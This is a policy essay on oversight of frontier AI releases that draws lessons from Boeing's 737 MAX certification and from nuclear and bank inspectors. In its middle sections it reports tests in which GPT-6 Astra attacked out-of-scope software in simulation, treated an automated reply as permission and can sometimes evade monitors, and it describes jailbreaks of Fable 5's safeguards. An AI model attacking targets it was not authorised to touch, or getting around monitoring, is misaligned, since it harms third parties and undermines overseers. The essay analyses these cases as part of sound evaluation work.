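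The House transportation committee's Democratic majority was harsher in its final report of September 2020. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a failure and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. Several of Boeing's authorised employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing staff had also discussed describing the software to outsiders as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new could mean more certification work and pilot training.

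The two investigations agree on the main failure. The FAA had experts, legal power and a detailed procedure, but it approved an aircraft without understanding one of its most dangerous parts. The investigations agree on this even though they had different purposes and a congressional majority has political reasons to be harsh.

### The 2020 law

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and assign them advisers from its own staff. The FAA can't delegate findings on new or unusual critical features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions, including those about how pilots will respond. The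 law penalizes managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA, and protects manufacturers' staff who report problems.

The rule on assumptions is the one most worth copying in AI. A government evaluator could leave routine tests to the developer but examine for itself every assumption the safety case depends on. If a company says its staff will stop a misbehaving AI agent within five minutes, the evaluator should ask to see them try it during a night shift, without warning.

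AI reviews could be fragmented in the same way. Suppose the NSA tests a model's hacking ability in May and CAISI tests its knowledge of biology in June. In July the developer gives the model a new tool that lets it work unattended for a week. That change could affect both risks, but each agency might assume the other had reviewed it. One team should receive a complete list of changes up to the day of release and have the authority to reopen any test.

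Aviation has safeguards that AI does not. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and crash investigators can usually recover recordings of a flight's last minutes. Officials can also use data from decades of flights to estimate rare failures. After the first MAX crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. No AI evaluator could yet make such a calculation with much confidence. Even with that estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

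### Inspectors on site

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's head later told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The inspectors have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without notice. The commission generally limits them to seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the operator.

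In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its examiners didn't follow, and the number of examinations dropped. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that institutions in the region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed. This is good evidence for regular examinations by people who can inspect the books, but it doesn't show that examiners based permanently in a bank do better than those who visit.

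Working on site also exposes inspectors to the company's habits of thought, so many agencies rotate them. But in Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop the false reports. Rotation can weaken personal ties, but each new auditor had the same financial interest in pleasing the client as the last.

Rotating the agency that supervises a firm may reveal more than rotating the individual supervisor. Many state-chartered American banks alternate between state and federal supervisors on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* uses this arrangement to compare how the two treat the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks reported more bad loans under federal supervision. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones had more failed and troubled banks. Capture by local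 industry explains some of the difference between state and federal supervisors, but so do staff characteristics.

When assessors rotate, the review team loses experience, which is scarce in AI. If an embedded assessor needs six months to learn a developer's systems, a two-year posting leaves 18 months of fully informed work, and a one-year posting only six. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once. Officials could also alternate the lead reviewer for each developer between two organisations. If one kept finding twice as many serious problems as the other in the same company's models, officials would have reason to examine how the other worked.

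## Whether an unfavourable finding changes a release

An evaluator that finds a serious problem has achieved little if the developer releases the model unchanged. The review may even help the developer by giving it something like an endorsement at almost no risk. There seems to be no public case from 2024 to early December 2026 in which a government evaluator's finding stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model. Developers have fixed safeguards in response to such findings, and they have held models back because of their own findings. The US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, but apparently not because of its own testers' findings.

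### The record since 2024

In the table, "nothing known" means that no change to the release has become public.

| Model | What prompted action | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Joint American and British tests | Nothing known | – |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Flaws that CAISI and UK AISI reported | The companies fixed flaws, some of them after release | The developers, who credit the tests |
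| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's own assessment | No general sale | Anthropic alone |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A report by Amazon researchers, by Anthropic's account | Both models went off the market; Fable 5 gained a new classifier | The US government ordered the restriction; Anthropic built the classifier |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI paused some internal work and added safeguards | OpenAI alone |
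| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI's test before release | Nothing known | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | UK AISI's test of a pre-release version | Nothing known | – |

This record is probably incomplete. Developers like to publicise repairs, which make them look responsive, but they have less reason to announce that a government test delayed a launch. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so one could have delayed a model without outsiders knowing.

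It is also hard to tell how much government testing contributes to an improvement. The British government release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, compared how long UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the institute's work as a way to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". But developers have their own testers and their own reasons to fix jailbreaks, so UK AISI can't take credit for the whole improvement. It also found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

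Developers have acted fastest on their own results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then paused work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards and began requiring models to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them. No government evaluator has publicly had that kind of effect, but a company can reverse a decision it made alone without anyone else's agreement.

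### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everybody. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

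Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The White House's worry about foreign access to Mythos may also have contributed to the order.

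Officials don't seem to have acted on a bad result from a government test. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The bypass Amazon found doesn't show that they tested badly, because it was narrow and Anthropic had said at launch that it didn't expect the safeguards to stop every jailbreak.

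Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

A government required the suspension, but the case is poor evidence that government testing affects releases. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its favourable opinion did not prevent the suspension, and an unfavourable one might have carried as little weight.

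### The test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. It based the test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real software projects. One of these cases probably came from a routine UK AISI exercise earlier in 2026, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The exercise consisted of 122 runs across seven models.

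In the new test, UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real network, because other AI models made up the responses to its commands. It ran without its cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's systems depend on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The software was outside the scope of the exercise. A more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts, which could explain part of the gap. But UK AISI found that Astra also engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity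 more often than the older models did.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September and published its system card the same day. UK AISI published its own report 25 days later, on 28 September. The system card had already described the test and reported that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that many more people probably read, left the finding out and described Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope".

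Sixty runs in 499 is 12 per cent, less than half the rate UK AISI later reported. The institute was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs. Customers deciding in early September whether to use Astra had only the lower figure.

The instructions in those 499 runs did not specify whether the internet was in bounds. When UK AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. Help Net Security's headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", therefore describes the much rarer result. With 500 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent, which is high for a model that many people leave to work unattended.

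In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved better than Sol, the reverse of UK AISI's result. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking problems, and Sol mounted substantial attacks on them 55.4 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Both OpenAI's and UK AISI's results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* sensibly treats OpenAI's results as evidence of better behaviour in the tested settings but no guarantee for others. Without UK AISI's test, the public would have seen only the comparison that favoured the new model.

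The released version of Astra had more protection than the one UK AISI tested. It had cyber classifiers, and OpenAI added automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped these safeguards, and it doesn't credit the British test. It also concedes that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

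The 29.2 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often the product attacks anyone, because UK AISI chose situations likely to bring the behaviour out and removed a safeguard designed to stop it. It also doesn't show how well the safeguards would have worked, since the test didn't include them. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which may have made it more likely to attack. UK AISI regards this as the main limitation and concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. Astra's suspicion isn't entirely reassuring, though, because in some earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted.

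Outsiders also cannot tell whether the finding affected OpenAI's decision. The company had the finding by 3 September and released the model anyway. It may have concluded, after careful thought, that the safeguards were enough. That would be easier to believe if it had announced before the test what result would delay the release.

UK AISI's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra also came out after OpenAI had released the model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* dates it to 1 December, about two weeks after the release. UK AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release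 version and that the public one had tighter safeguards. The network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The finding was useful even though it didn't change the release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited it when urging organisations to reassess their risks. Publishing the results on launch day would have given them two more weeks to do so.

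### Powers to stop or withdraw a model

The European Union has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to follow up an evaluation by the AI Office with a demand, under Article 93 of the AI Act, that the developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials can first negotiate and then make the developer's promises binding. Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a demand or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

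As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted a frontier model or fined its developer under these powers. Four months is a short time to evaluate a model, negotiate and reach a decision that would survive in court. Developers can also still release a model without asking permission, so the powers don't amount to a licensing requirement.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, so none has taken place under it yet. It goes further than California's two auditing laws, which don't require developers to hire an auditor. But an auditor who reports a serious failing can't stop a release, and would have to rely on the company, a court or the public to act.

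At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power of preclearance. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, which was in committee in late 2026, would come closest to creating one, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Export controls are the only power that any of these governments is known to have used to take a frontier model off the market. Congress did not write them for AI evaluation, and they don't require a test.

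### Repair without a veto

Supporters of voluntary review can argue that a developer will fix most serious problems once it knows about them, because it doesn't want its product to cause a disaster or its name to appear in a critical government report. Officials also get results within days, without hearings or lawyers. OpenAI's system card offers some support for this view. The company published an embarrassing British finding on launch day, though no American law seems to have required it to.

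The added benefit of a power to refuse release would depend on how many problems developers already fix. Suppose 20 of every 100 models pose a serious danger, and an evaluator detects 16 of them but also wrongly flags four safe models.

| What follows a bad finding | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Developers fix half the detected dangers | 12 | 0 |
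| Developers fix 14 of the 16 | 6 | 0 |
| No release until the developer fixes the danger | 4 | 4 |

If developers fix only half, a power to refuse release keeps eight more dangerous models from the public, which seems well worth four needless delays. If they fix 14 of the 16, it stops only two more, and the benefits and harms are much more evenly balanced. Nobody outside the institutes and the companies knows which figure is nearer the truth. The institutes could publish how many serious problems they reported each year and how many of those the developers fixed before release, after release or not at all. Attackers would learn nothing useful from these counts.

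Reputation is a weaker check than early repair because it works only if customers learn of a problem in time and care about it. A company that discloses a bad result deep in a long document and releases the model the same day probably loses few sales. Customers also have no known safer alternative if competitors' models behave no better or haven't been tested.

### The price of a power to refuse

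The argument for a veto is about the evaluator's independence as well as safety. An evaluator that cannot block a release has to persuade the developer, so it has a reason to word its findings in ways the developer will accept. Outsiders also learn very little from an approval by a body that could never have withheld it.

A veto would not guarantee that an unfavourable finding changes a release. An evaluator who knows that calling a risk "serious" will cost a company weeks of sales and prompt calls from ministers may decide that "moderate" is close enough. In the Fable 5 case, the people who tested the model and the people who could stop it worked in different parts of the government, and the testers seem to have had little influence. Giving a minister a veto could therefore leave the evaluator with no more influence than before.

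Delay also harms users. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access for more than two weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The classifier that followed blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make defensive security work harder. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but the warning is plausible if any narrow jailbreak is enough to stop a release, since every known safeguard has some.

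The government's use of its power also changed how Anthropic behaved towards it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, teams for "shared government priorities" and significant computing power for government research. These commitments could improve the tests, but they would also make the evaluators more reliant on a company they are supposed to judge.

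The personal blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) quotes an Axios interview from September in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked". If the quotation is fair, he was praising obedience rather than a good test result. If an official can veto a release and there are no published criteria, a company would be sensible to spend its money on its relationship with that official.

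Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A limited version might keep most of the benefit. The evaluator would publish its criterion before the test, and a written finding that a model had failed would delay the release for, say, 14 days. That count would pause if the developer was slow to answer questions. A longer delay would need a decision by a separate official, with public reasons and a right of appeal.

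If the criterion for failure had been an unrequested attack in more than 5 per cent of runs without safeguards, Astra would have failed, and OpenAI would have had 14 days to show that the complete product was safer. UK AISI could have repeated its 500 simulations with the classifiers and monitoring switched on. If it had seen no attacks, it could have put the rate in those situations below about 0.6 per cent, and customers would have known that on the day of the release.
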